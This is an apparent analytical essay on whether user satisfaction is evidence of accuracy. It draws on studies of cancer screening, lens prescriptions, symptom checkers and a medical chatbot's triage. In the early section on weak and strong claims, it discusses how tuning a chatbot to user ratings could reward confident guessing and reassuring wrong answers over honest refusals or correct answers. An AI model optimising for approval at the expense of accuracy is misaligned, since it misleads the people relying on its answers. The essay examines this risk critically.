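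Cancer screening is a more serious example. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) defines overdiagnosis as the detection of an abnormality that poses no substantial threat to health and that the patient gains nothing from knowing about, and notes that it can rarely be identified in an individual. Someone whose cancer a scan missed may well be angry when it is found, but someone who has surgery for a tumour that would never have caused harm survives and is likely to be grateful for the scan. *COVID-19 and Cancer Detection in Russia* describes how stories of such survivors help to promote mass screening, although nobody can tell which of them needed treatment.

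Doctors can misread the results too. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* examines the promotion of lung scans in Taiwan, including to women, few of whom smoke. Insurance claims for lung surgery in women rose from about 800 in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2018. The scans found many early cancers, patients with early cancers did well, and doctors took this as proof that screening worked. But patients whose tumours were harmless would have done just as well without a scan, so doctors would see good outcomes even if screening saved nobody.

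People's approval of cancer screening may not depend much on how well a particular test performs. In a British survey of 603 people, *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, 93% said that routine screening is almost always a good idea, but only 51% had heard of cancers that grow too slowly to cause problems. Some screening does save lives, so people who approve of it may be right.

### A weak claim and a strong one

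The argument so far supports only the claim that user approval is weak evidence that a tool is correct. Sceptics of AI trained on user feedback often make a stronger claim, that approval becomes misleading once someone tunes a tool to increase it.

The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one. If right answers always satisfied 90% of users and wrong answers 80%, a developer who kept choosing the version with the higher ratings would slowly get a more accurate tool. The strong claim is true only if there is some way of raising approval that is easier than being right and sometimes conflicts with being right.

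Suppose a developer has two versions of the tax chatbot. The careful version is right 90% of the time and satisfies 89% of its users, as before. The second version is right only 60% of the time, but it is so reassuring that users are satisfied with 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. It satisfies 92% of its users overall, so a developer who goes by ratings will choose it.

Nahar and colleagues found that users rated a chatbot's false answers higher than its refusals to answer. Some participants received a few refusals, which scored only 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, or 1.9 when they were rare and came with a reason. False answers scored about 3.0. A chatbot designed to maximize these ratings would always guess when it lacked the answer, even if the guess was certain to be wrong.

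Participants rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. At the end of the session, they also tended to agree that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information (average 4.1 out of 5). They seem to have approved of refusals in principle but disliked receiving them. The researchers warn that training a model on such ratings could teach it to guess, although they did not train one.

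Their results also complicate the strong claim. When participants rated the chatbot as a whole, those who had received refusals did not rate it significantly lower than those who had not. A developer who tuned a chatbot to overall ratings might therefore have little reason either to make it guess or to stop it from guessing.

### Gross failures and possible refutations

Defenders of ratings can rightly reply that a drop in satisfaction still reveals gross failure. The calculation above understates how well it does so, because it treats all wrong answers as equally satisfying. Suppose a software fault makes the tax chatbot answer 30% of questions with gibberish, which satisfies only 10% of the people who receive it. Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, as before, but satisfaction now falls from 89% to 65%. Any company would notice that drop within a day, and it would be foolish to ignore a warning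 that takes so little effort to get.

A drop in satisfaction can signal a problem, but steady satisfaction is much less informative. Satisfaction doesn't drop when errors are subtle or have been there from the start. If a machine has always prescribed lenses that are slightly too strong, its owners have no better period to compare with.

Researchers can test the weak claim for any particular tool by collecting ratings from ordinary users, having experts who have not seen the ratings check the same outputs against a reference standard, and comparing how often correct and incorrect outputs satisfied users. The claim would be false for that tool if correct outputs satisfied users at least five times as often as incorrect ones (a likelihood ratio of 5 or more), since a single satisfied user would then raise a 70% chance of correctness to at least 92%. Researchers should also examine welcome and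 unwelcome errors separately, because users might catch nearly all the unwelcome ones but hardly any of the welcome ones.

Showing that satisfied people also report good results would not be enough. *Patients Satisfied with Care Report Better Quality of Life and Self-Rated Health* (Baumbach, Frese and colleagues, 2023) found such a link among 4,925 hospital patients in Germany. But the patients supplied both ratings, so the link could come from patients who rate everything generously, a problem that also complicates the mortality studies.

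The likelihood ratio for a tool can also change. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises experiments in which users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a language model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy. A tool that warns people when it is unsure might therefore get more trustworthy ratings, provided its makers don't remove the warnings because users dislike them.

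To refute the strong claim, developers would have to tune a tool for user approval and show that its accuracy, measured against a reference standard, held steady or improved. The test would have to include questions where the right answer is unwelcome, such as whether a user owes more tax than expected, because even someone who accepts the strong claim would expect accuracy to improve on questions where people want the right answer and can recognise it.

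## Do people notice a lens prescription that is wrong in one direction?

Young people usually notice glasses with too little minus power, because distant objects look blurred. They often don't notice too much minus power, because their eyes can make up for it. Glasses are therefore a useful test of whether user satisfaction can reveal bias in one direction. Researchers can measure the error in dioptres, and several teams have asked people which lenses they liked.

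### How a young eye hides extra minus power

A short-sighted eye bends light too strongly, so the image of a distant object forms in front of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A minus lens spreads the light before it enters the eye, which moves the image back. A minus lens that is too strong moves the image too far, behind the retina. A young eye can correct this by accommodation, the process it uses to focus on close objects. The lens inside the eye becomes rounder and more powerful, which moves the image forward onto the retina and makes the object look sharp again.

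Accommodation can only add power. If glasses have too little minus, the image stays in front of the retina, and focusing harder makes the blur worse. The ability to accommodate also declines with age, and people over 60 have little or none left. For an eye that needs −2.00 D, distant letters would look roughly like this:

| Lens | Wearer aged 20 | Wearer aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.50 D | Blurred | Blurred |
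| −2.00 D | Sharp | Sharp |
| −2.50 D | Sharp, with 0.50 D of extra focusing | Blurred |
| −3.00 D | Sharp, with 1.00 D of extra focusing | More blurred |

The 20-year-old sees sharp letters through a range of lenses, and the correct lens is the weakest of them. If she turned a dial until the letters looked clear, she could stop anywhere in that range. Even if she stopped at random, any mistake would be a lens that is too strong.

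Long-sighted people need plus lenses, but a young long-sighted person may not notice that a prescription has too little plus, because they can focus harder to make up for it. This prescription, too, is more negative than it should be.

Examiners avoid this problem by starting with a blurred chart. In the version described in *Optometrist-guided versus self-driven subjective refraction using tunable optics* (Salvador-Roger, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026), the examiner first adds enough plus power to blur the chart, so that accommodating would only blur it more. The examiner then removes the plus in steps of 0.25 D, judging each step by how far down the chart the patient can read correctly rather than by whether the patient likes how the letters look. When the patient can't read at least three letters of the next line, the examiner goes back one step and stops.

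This approach is standard teaching, at least in Britain. In *Subjective refraction and prescribing styles used by UK optometrists*, Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2025) surveyed 204 optometrists, and 185 remembered being taught at university to "push the plus". The researchers worry that some optometrists push it too far. They asked about a patient who had no trouble seeing at a distance, but for whom an instrument suggested 0.50 D more plus. Of the 164 optometrists who answered fully, 46 would have started from that reading and prescribed it.

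Wisse, Muijzer and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of an Independent Web-Based Tool for Measuring Visual Acuity*, show how well accommodation can hide an error. They studied an online eye test from the Dutch company Easee, which people take with a phone and a computer screen. Healthy volunteers aged 18 to 40 took the test and then saw an optometrist, and the researchers measured how well they could read through each prescription. With the improved version of the software, the results were:

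| Eyes | Average error of the online test | Letters lost compared with the optometrist's prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Long-sighted (17) | 0.50 D too little plus | About 1.5 |
| Short-sighted or normal (104) | 0.13 D too little minus | About 5.5 |

The long-sighted eyes had the larger average error but lost fewer letters, and that loss could have been due to chance. The online test had missed nearly all of their long-sightedness, and the researchers think accommodation probably made up for it. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 long-sighted eyes, and some individual eyes had larger errors than the averages show. Astigmatism, an uneven curvature of the eye that also blurs vision, doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the online test missed about 0.2 D of it in both groups.

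### A few seconds with each lens

If people don't notice extra minus power, or even like it, they should be happy to choose it when comparing lenses. This seems to have happened in the study by Ohlendorf and colleagues, where participants liked the automated prescription at least as much as the standard refraction and the partly adjusted version, although it was about 0.35 D more negative than either. The researchers suggest that extra minus power slightly raises the contrast of the image, and that short-sighted people in particular prefer this to the blur from a lens that is too positive.

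On average, participants read about one letter fewer with the automated prescription than with the partly adjusted version, and one and a half fewer than with the standard refraction. But they had little chance to notice this in the preference test, because the examiner switched quickly between the stored prescriptions while they looked at a single line of five letters. Even with the automated prescription, 96% of eyes could read a smaller line, so nearly everyone could probably read the letters through all three prescriptions and had to choose by how the letters looked. The researchers recommend that future studies use letters at the limit of each person's sight, or more natural scenes.

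Another possible explanation for the preferences is that participants cared more about the astigmatism correction than about the extra minus power. The examiner re-measured astigmatism only for the standard refraction, so the automated and partly adjusted prescriptions both contained the machine's correction for it. These two differed by 0.36 D in overall power, yet participants liked them about equally and liked the standard refraction less. But when participants compared only these two, more chose the automated one, which fits the contrast explanation better, though the study can't separate the two explanations.

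### Three weeks with each pair

People might judge lenses better if they wore them in daily life. In a trial published in 1996, Bullimore, Adams and colleagues, in *Acceptance of auto-refractor and clinician prescriptions*, recruited people aged 17 to 57 from a university community. Each participant received two pairs of glasses in a frame of their choice, one with a prescription from a machine and one with a prescription from a clinician. They wore each pair for at least three weeks, and neither they nor the researchers dealing with them knew which was which. The researchers then asked whether they would have been happy with each pair if they had paid $100 for it. The 194 people who finished the trial answered as follows:

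| | Happy with the machine's pair | Unhappy with the machine's pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Happy with the clinician's pair** | 115 | 42 |
| **Unhappy with the clinician's pair** | 20 | 17 |

In a survey of only the people wearing the machine's prescriptions, 135 of 194, or 70%, would have said they were happy with their glasses. That figure alone doesn't show how the machine compared with a clinician, or how much of the dissatisfaction was due to its prescriptions. The clinician's glasses satisfied 157 people, or 81%, so the machine did worse. But 17 of the 59 people who were unhappy with the machine's glasses were also unhappy with the clinician's.

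Having each person judge both pairs also makes the result more precise. If half the participants had received the machine's glasses and half the clinician's, with the same 70% and 81% results, the margin of error on the 11-point gap would have been about 12 points, so the gap could easily have been chance. With everyone judging both pairs, the margin is about 8 points. Some people are happy with almost any glasses and others with hardly any, and this variation can hide a real difference between two groups. Here 132 people gave the same answer about both pairs, so the difference comes entirely from the other 62, who preferred the clinician's pair by about two to one.

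The same pattern appeared when participants chose which pair to keep. Ninety-nine chose the clinician's pair, 54 chose the machine's, and the other 41 found them equally acceptable. Participants also rated their vision as better with the clinician's glasses and found them easier to get used to, although eye chart results did not differ significantly between the pairs. This supports asking users, who had apparently noticed something the chart did not detect. The 2024 study of adaptation described earlier seems to reanalyse this trial, so it is not independent evidence.

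The answers also give a rough idea of how strongly one customer's satisfaction indicates that a prescription is right. If every clinician's prescription had been right and every machine's wrong, the likelihood ratio for satisfaction would have been 81/70, or about 1.16. Many of the machine's prescriptions must have been fine, so the true ratio was probably higher. Nobody could have estimated the ratio from the 70% figure alone.

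The trial compared two sources of prescriptions, so it doesn't show how much of the machine's disadvantage came from extra minus power. Having the same person compare both prescriptions cancels out differences in how generously people rate, but it can't reveal a difference that nobody perceives. People may not perceive the difference even after wearing the lenses for longer.

### Younger and older wearers

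If accommodation hides errors, older people should be better at noticing them. The field study in India, *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor*, allows a check, because its participants were aged 15 to 70. They looked through trial lenses set to each prescription, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred:

| Age | Preferred the examiner's | Preferred the machine's | No preference |
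|---|---|---|---|
| 15–40 (438 people) | 174 | 168 | 96 |
| 41–70 (270 people) | 123 | 65 | 82 |

The younger group was evenly split, while the older group preferred the examiner's prescription to the machine's by nearly two to one. The two prescriptions differed by about half a dioptre on average, in one direction or the other, and this figure barely changed with age, so bigger errors in older eyes don't explain the preference. But with the machine's prescription, the older group read about two fewer letters on the eye chart, and the younger group only half a letter fewer.

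This could be because younger eyes compensated for some of the errors, but older people differ in other ways, and some participants had early cataracts. The machine's readings were also only 0.09 D more negative on average, so many of its individual errors must have been in the positive direction, which accommodation can't compensate for at any age.

*Investigation of the Accuracy of a Low-Cost, Portable Autorefractor* (Joseph, Varadaraj and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial by several of the same researchers. They enrolled 400 patients aged 18 to 40 in southern India, who were to wear two pairs of glasses for a week each, one made to an examiner's prescription and the other to the machine's. Of the 301 who completed both weeks, 152 preferred the examiner's prescription and 149 the machine's. The researchers conclude that where eye care is scarce, people could get glasses based on the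 machine's prescription alone.

The even split is weak evidence that wearers can't tell a biased prescription from a correct one, because there was almost no bias to notice. Even its direction is unclear. The published average difference is −0.07 D, with limits of agreement from −0.68 to 0.83 D. The average should lie midway between the limits, which would make it about +0.07 D, so at least one sign must be wrong. Either way, the bias is less than a third of the smallest step opticians usually use in prescriptions. The trial therefore supports using this machine for young adults, but provides little evidence on whether they would notice a larger bias.

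The field study's affiliations include PlenOptika, the company developing the device, and three of its researchers also worked on the later trial. The masking should have kept this from influencing the preferences participants reported.

### When people test their own eyes

Salvador-Roger and colleagues asked 66 people aged 18 to 44 to find their own prescription by adjusting a variable-power lens and deciding when to stop, a decision the examiner makes in an ordinary eye test. An optometrist also tested them with the same equipment. The self-directed results were about 0.15 dioptres more negative than the optometrist's. The shift was clearer in people who were long-sighted or needed almost no correction, and the researchers attribute it to poorer control of accommodation.

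The shift is small, and the two methods gave similar sharpness on the chart. An optometrist supervised the self-directed sessions, so people alone at home might do worse. Because the equipment was identical and only the guidance differed, this is still good evidence that people who judge clarity for themselves tend to stop at slightly too much minus power.

Easee's online test does much worse with long-sighted people than with short-sighted people. *Real world data on digital remote refraction in a healthy population* (van der Zee, Jamal and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from people who took the test at home in 2021 and 2022. On average, the results differed from users' existing prescriptions by only 0.01 D for short-sighted eyes, but were 0.73 D more negative for long-sighted eyes. The software identified only 44% of the long-sighted eyes as long-sighted. The test relies partly on a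 questionnaire about near and far vision, and a young long-sighted person who accommodates without knowing it may report no trouble with either.

The researchers used user satisfaction to help decide which prescriptions counted as correct. They had no fresh examination to compare with, so their reference standard was the prescription for the glasses each user already had. To exclude bad prescriptions, they kept only users who could read small letters through those glasses and rated their satisfaction with them at 4 or 5 out of 5, which left 6,386 of 14,680 eyes.

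The two criteria probably removed many glasses that were too weak. But the users were aged 18 to 45, and most of them could have read small letters happily through lenses with somewhat too much minus. The close agreement for short-sighted eyes therefore shows only that the online test matches glasses people like. If those glasses tend to be too strong, the test's results do too. For long-sighted users, the existing glasses may have had too little plus, which would make the test's true error larger than 0.73 D.

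Easee commissioned the study, though outside statisticians checked the analysis. The study reports raw results, but an optometrist reviews each Easee customer's case before issuing a prescription.

People notice when a device is badly wrong. Buthelezi, Hlungwani and colleagues (2024), in *Refractive error accuracy and user perceptions of a smartphone home-based tester*, tested the EyeQue, a small attachment that turns a phone into a home eye test, on 104 students at a South African university. The average reading was −1.12 D, compared with −0.18 D from a standard refraction. Individual readings varied widely, and 82% were off by more than 0.50 D. Participants read about 16 fewer letters on average with the device's prescription than with the examiner's. Their average vision with the device's prescription was no better than the unaided vision of the weakest eye in the study.

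The researchers put both prescriptions into unmarked frames and let the students look through them. Of the students, 81% said the examiner's prescription gave clearer vision, 19% saw no difference, and nobody preferred the device's. They were more favorable about the device in general. Only 33% were dissatisfied with using it, and 27% would recommend it to a friend, while 24% would not and the rest were unsure. Since 28 people would recommend the device and only 20 saw no difference between the prescriptions, at least eight would recommend it even though they had found its lenses less clear. They may have liked the convenience, or thought it would work better for someone else.

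People can also rate a device as convenient when its readings are modestly biased. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-based Autorefractor Compared with Criterion-standard Refraction* (2018) reports on the Netra, another phone-based device, in 87 adults. Its readings were 0.27 D more negative than an examiner's, a difference the researchers consider small but clinically significant. Users scored its ease of use at 75 out of 100, which the researchers interpret as good patient acceptance. The score describes how people found the test, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted glasses made from its readings.

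The direction of a device's bias can also change from one study to another. In *Comparing low-cost handheld autorefractors*, Agarwal, Bloom and colleagues (2019) tested the Netra on older patients in Bangalore and found a bias of 0.61 D in the opposite direction. Correcting the device using the earlier result would have made it less accurate for these patients.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer more accurate devices. Sightsavers' *Better one or two* summarises a systematic review of 12 articles on portable devices, in which patients preferred the two most accurate. The Netra did badly on both accuracy and preference, but it was also slow to use, which patients would have disliked even if its readings had been perfect. The review suggests that preferences can help separate good devices from poor ones, but a buyer choosing between two good devices would still need to measure their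 bias.

### Which mistakes bring people back

Complaints to opticians are consistent with people noticing blur more than extra minus power. In the return visits that Beesley and colleagues studied, too much plus or too little minus accounted for 26% of the prescription-related causes, and the opposite errors accounted for 11%.

The patients' ages suggest that accommodation doesn't explain the whole difference. Among people under 50 who complained of blurred distance vision, 17 had lenses that were too positive and 3 had lenses that were too negative. Among people over 60, the numbers were 31 and 3. The older patients could hardly accommodate, so lenses that were too negative should have blurred their vision too, yet very few came back with that problem. The numbers are small, but the most likely explanation is that optometrists had made more mistakes in the positive direction to begin with.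 The researchers agree. They blame the teaching that tells optometrists to "push the plus", and want more attention to its risks. Their advice is sensible for the patients they saw, but a young person whose lenses are too negative has less reason to come back.

People also sometimes reject a lens that is right. *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction* (Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel, 2026) describes a long-sighted 26-year-old who had never worn glasses and needed about +4.00 D. The software being tested advised against prescribing the full amount at once, because the patient would probably not tolerate it, and recommended increasing it in stages. If the patient had tried both a full and a partial correction for a week, they might well have preferred the partial one. It could also have been the better prescription for the time being, even though the full correction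 was the more accurate measure of the patient's long-sightedness.

### When two examiners disagree

All these comparisons treat the examiner's prescription as correct or nearly correct. *Ametropia detection using a novel, compact wavefront autorefractor* (Hernández, Gil and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. One of five hospital optometrists refracted each of 75 patients, and a sixth optometrist, who did not know the first result, refracted them again. The researchers then measured the same eyes with a portable machine.

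| Comparison | Average difference | Limits of agreement around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital optometrists and sixth optometrist | 0.26 D | ±0.63 D |
| Hospital optometrists and machine | 0.24 D | ±1.11 D |
| Sixth optometrist and machine | 0.02 D | ±1.09 D |

The sixth optometrist's prescriptions were more negative than the others', and the machine's average matched them almost exactly. The machine would therefore have appeared biased towards minus if the study had used only the hospital optometrists, but not if it had used only the sixth. The researchers report that none of these differences was statistically significant, but that is hard to believe of the gap between the optometrists, which was about seven times its standard error by their own figures.

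This weakens the evidence that the machine in the German study was biased. One examiner did all the refractions in that study, and the apparent bias of 0.35 D is not much larger than the difference between these optometrists. If that examiner tended to prescribe more plus power than most, some of the apparent bias came from the examiner. PlenOptika employs some of the researchers on the Spanish study and benefits if people think examiners are unreliable, but the disagreement between the optometrists doesn't depend on the company's machine.

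The limits of agreement show that the two sets of optometrists agreed with each other much more closely, patient by patient, than either did with the machine, so it would be wrong to conclude that examiners are no better than machines. Researchers can reduce the problem by using several examiners, or by giving patients eye drops that temporarily stop accommodation. The 2018 study of the Netra found similar results with and without such drops, so the device's negative lean in that group was probably not just an examiner's habit.

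Automation doesn't have to introduce a bias either. The software that Salah-Mabed and colleagues tested tells an optometrist what to ask at each step of the refraction and interprets the patient's answers. In 107 patients, its results differed from an expert's by only 0.01 D on average, with limits of about ±0.55 D. Both methods started from the same machine reading, which probably helped them agree. The researchers had not studied how comfortable patients found the resulting prescriptions, but named this as a likely next step.

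### Whether a small excess does harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from children whose doctors deliberately prescribed too much minus to treat intermittent exotropia, in which one eye drifts outwards from time to time. The extra minus makes the eyes accommodate, which also turns them inwards and can help to keep them straight. *Optical and Visual Diet in Myopia* describes a randomised trial by Chen and colleagues in which children wore lenses with 2.50 D of excess minus for a year and 1.25 D for the next six months. They became more short-sighted than the comparison group. *Effectiveness of treatment approaches for childhood exotropia*, a systematic review, adds that the difference was still there in a three-year extension of the study but did not grow after treatment stopped.

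A smaller trial found no such effect. In *A randomized trial evaluating efficacy of overminus lenses combined with prism*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave 30 children aged 3 to 6 lenses with the same excess of 2.50 D, together with prisms, which shift the image sideways. After a year, the treated children's average refraction was +1.43 D, compared with +1.42 D in 30 untreated children. However, refractions within each group varied by more than a dioptre, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of half a dioptre.

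Both trials are weak evidence about adults whose glasses are slightly too strong. The excess in the trials was about seven times the 0.35 D in the German study, and the children's eyes were still growing. For adults, discomfort is the more likely problem. Salvador-Roger and colleagues think that even a very small bias could bother some people, particularly those who are long-sighted or have trouble changing focus. Many others may wear slightly overminused glasses for years without any ill effect, and it would be reasonable for them to be satisfied even though the prescription was wrong.

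## Do ratings of symptom checkers and medical chatbots track their accuracy?

Someone who types "chest pain since this morning" into a health app gets one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. They probably know little about the subject and may never learn whether the answer was right. Several research teams have measured both the accuracy of such tools and people's opinions of them, but seldom in a way that allows a direct comparison.

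### How a symptom checker works

A symptom checker is a website or app that suggests possible causes for the symptoms a user enters. Ada, one of the best known, starts with questions about basic facts such as age and sex, then about the main complaint. Each answer helps determine the next question. After about seven minutes, Ada lists up to five possible conditions with a probability for each and advises the user how urgently to seek care. Rheport, a simpler German tool for rheumatic diseases, uses a fixed questionnaire and flags a likely inflammatory disease if the weighted total of the answers reaches a threshold.

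A symptom checker can be wrong about the condition, the urgency or both. Mistakes about urgency are often more dangerous, because a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong disease in mind will still see a doctor. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage. Over-triage sends people to more urgent care than they need, which wastes their time and the hospital's, while under-triage sends them to less urgent care, which can be fatal.

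A trial at a German emergency department shows why these errors should be counted separately. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024) covers 437 patients who completed both apps in 2021. Two doctors later agreed on each case's urgency (emergency, urgent, routine or self-care). The first row below gives Ada's results. The other two show how a tool that gave all these patients the same advice would have done.

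| Advice | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| "Emergency" for everyone | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| "Urgent" for everyone | 55% | 27% | 18% |

A tool that rated every case urgent would have been right far more often than Ada, but it would have under-triaged all 117 emergency patients. Rating every case an emergency would have avoided under-triage but given no help in deciding who could stay at home.

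Even separate rates can mislead, because they depend on the mix of patients. Ada under-triaged 13% of all patients, but 26% of the emergencies (31 of 117). It gave overly cautious advice to all 15 patients who could have looked after themselves.

Ada erred mostly towards caution, over-triaging about four patients for every one it under-triaged. This pattern may not be limited to one hospital. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-triage rates of 8% to 29% for the tools it covered, but 57% for Ada, which one of the reviewed studies used for comparison.

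Patients may have little reason to complain about either kind of error. Someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily gets the good news from a doctor that nothing is seriously wrong and, as with other credence goods, may not realise that the trip was unnecessary. Someone wrongly told to wait will often recover anyway, and the few who are seriously harmed may be unable to rate the app.

### Ratings from patients who had not seen the answer

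Knitza and colleagues also compared the apps' suggested conditions with the diagnosis patients had when they left hospital, and asked the patients what they thought of each app:

| | Ada | Symptoma |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion matched the discharge diagnosis | 14% | 4% |
| First suggestion matched it or was plausible | 58% | 38% |
| Failed to suggest a potentially life-threatening diagnosis | 13% | 14% |
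| Patients who found it easy or very easy to use | 88% | 78% |
| Net promoter score | −34 | −47 |

The accuracy figures describe apps from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. The test was also harsh, because the hospital's doctors had laboratory results and scans that the apps lacked.

The net promoter score comes from business research, where Reichheld introduced it in 2003. It asks how likely people are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product to a friend. People who answer 9 or 10 count as promoters, and people who answer 0 to 6 count as detractors. The score is

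net promoter score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The Net Promoter Score can run from −100 to +100. For Ada, 21% of patients were promoters and 55% were detractors, which gives −34. The remaining patients answered 7 or 8 and count as neither. The score would have been 0 if every patient had answered 8, but −100 if they had all answered 6, the same as if they had all answered 0.

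Ada looks much more popular elsewhere. It averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars in Apple's German app store, and in two earlier studies that allowed only a yes or no answer, 73% and 85% of patients said they would recommend it. Knitza and colleagues think the strictness of the net promoter score is the main reason for the difference. The raters also differed, because people who rate an app in a store have chosen to download it, whereas these patients had come to hospital for something else.

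A more important problem with using any of the trial's ratings to judge correctness is that the patients never saw what the apps suggested. A patient whose condition Ada identified exactly and a patient whose heart attack it missed had much the same experience of answering questions on a tablet for several minutes. The score of −34 therefore can't mean that patients had noticed Ada's mistakes, and a score of +34 would not have shown that its suggestions were right. Some patients may have given low scores because they were sensibly reluctant to recommend a tool whose answer they hadn't seen.

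Even so, patients preferred Ada, the app that was better at diagnosis, which gives some support for trusting ratings. Ada typically took two minutes longer than Symptoma, so patients weren't just rewarding the quicker app. Questions that follow sensibly from earlier answers may be easier for patients to answer and also give the software better information. If so, ratings can carry some information about accuracy even when patients don't know whether the diagnosis was right.

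But this comparison covers only two apps, and the more popular one would also be the more accurate one half the time by chance. The two apps also missed life-threatening diagnoses about equally often, so a hospital that chose Ada for its ratings would have got better diagnoses on average, but hardly any extra protection against one of the most serious failures.

Showing patients the suggestions might not have made their ratings more informative. Symptoma gave its first suggestion an average probability of 75% when it matched the discharge diagnosis and 79% when it was clearly different. Ada's averages were 51% and 40%, so its probabilities were a better guide to whether the suggestion was right. If patients are impressed by confident predictions, they might have rated Symptoma's wrong suggestions at least as highly as its right ones.

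### Popular tools with little or nothing to say

*Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)* (Knitza, Mohn and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial in which patients did not have to rate the tools blind. In the trial, 164 new patients at a rheumatology clinic completed both tools before their appointments. Doctors eventually diagnosed an inflammatory rheumatic disease, such as rheumatoid arthritis, in 54 of them. The researchers tested whether the tools could identify these patients.

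Rheport and Ada mostly couldn't tell which patients had an inflammatory disease. Rheport flagged 29 of the 54 patients who had one, but also 53 of the 110 who didn't. A flag was only about 1.1 times as common among patients with the disease as among the others, so it was almost no help in identifying who was ill. Rheport's overall accuracy was 52%. Ada's was 57% based on its first suggestion and 54% based on all of them. Telling every patient that they had no inflammatory disease would have been right 67% of the time, although it would have missed everyone who needed treatment.

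Most patients still said they would recommend each tool to friends and other patients (64% for Ada and 67% for Rheport). On the System Usability Scale, a set of ten statements about how easy a product is to use, the typical score was 75 out of 100 for Ada and 77.5 for Rheport. A score of 68 is commonly treated as average.

Other doctors had already referred these patients because their symptoms looked suspicious, which made the two groups harder for the tools to tell apart. The survey answers may also have been reasonable. If the patients filled in the survey before their appointment, they didn't yet know their diagnosis, and some may have valued the questions as a way to prepare for seeing the doctor. Still, the trial shows that about two thirds of patients may recommend a tool that is hardly better than a coin toss at this task.

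The free questionnaire *Rheumatic?*, developed by specialists and patients from several European countries, is an even clearer case. The public version asks between 17 and 76 questions and then offers a downloadable summary of the user's symptoms, with no diagnosis or advice about seeking care. Jakobi, Boy and colleagues (2025) asked 105 new patients at a rheumatology clinic to rate it. The average usability score was 78, slightly higher than the typical scores for Ada and Rheport in the earlier trial. Since the tool gives no answer, correctness can't have contributed to that score.

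The net promoter score was −15, with 26% promoters and 41% detractors. The average rating was 6.7 out of 10, so patients were lukewarm overall. Of the 14 patients interviewed, one described the questionnaire as a pleasant way to pass the time before the appointment, and another said it made them feel taken care of. But many users saw no immediate benefit. That seems a fair criticism of a tool that asks dozens of questions and gives no answer, and it suggests that willingness to recommend depends on more than ease of use. Patients noticed that they had received no answer, but a wrong answer is much harder to notice.

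### Users who have had time to find out

A survey of people who used the Isabel symptom checker at home gives a better reason for trusting users. People describe their symptoms in everyday language, and Isabel returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In an earlier test on written cases, it listed the right diagnosis first 44% of the time, compared with an average of 34% for 23 symptom checkers.

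*Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* (Meyer, 2020) analysed 329 responses from registered American users of the Isabel symptom checker. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 90% said it had given them useful information, 91% said they would use it again, and 76% said it had given them insights that led them closer to a correct diagnosis.

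Nobody checked these answers against medical records, but Meyer argues that patients would learn enough over time to judge whether Isabel's suggestions had been accurate. Most had used the tool between two weeks and four months before the survey, so there had been time for test results, referrals and treatment. This is an advantage over the waiting-room studies and over the telemedicine ratings that patients gave immediately after their visits. Only 60% found Isabel easy to use, while 84% found it useful for diagnosis, so their opinion of its usefulness was not just an opinion of the website.

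However, time only helps people who find out what was wrong with them. After using Isabel, 30% of respondents had not seen a doctor. Even if their symptoms went away, they wouldn't know from that which of the suggested diagnoses, if any, was right. The tool advised 26 respondents to go to an emergency department, and 12 did not go. If they recovered, they might have concluded that the advice was wrong or that they had been lucky.

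Some of the benefits people described could also have been harms. Of the 69 respondents who explained how Isabel had affected their finances, 34 mentioned visiting the doctor less. This is a benefit only if the skipped visits were unnecessary. Otherwise it is under-triage, and a patient who feels fine may not know whether they needed the visit.

The sample probably favoured satisfied users too. The company helped email about 4,000 registered users, and the researchers accepted only the first 385 replies because they couldn't afford more gift cards. People who had given up on Isabel after a bad suggestion were presumably less likely to reply quickly. The 76% figure is therefore better evidence that many users found Isabel helpful than that its suggestions were usually right.

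### Which way chatbots err

Many people now ask a general chatbot about their symptoms instead of using a symptom checker. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, partly to advise people how urgently to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

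When the right answer was clear, ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases and badly on the least and most urgent ones. It over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, mostly by suggesting an ordinary appointment, and under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. Errors at either end of the urgency scale can only go one way, but that doesn't explain why they were so much more common there. An average over all cases would partly hide this pattern, because too much caution in mild cases would offset too little in emergencies.

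The 52% figure comes from only four case descriptions, covering an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

The explanations ChatGPT Health gave for the asthma case suggest why a patient might not notice the problem. In one, it correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough. It then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. This would probably look careful and reassuring to someone without medical training, but the study involved no patients, so it has no ratings to confirm this.

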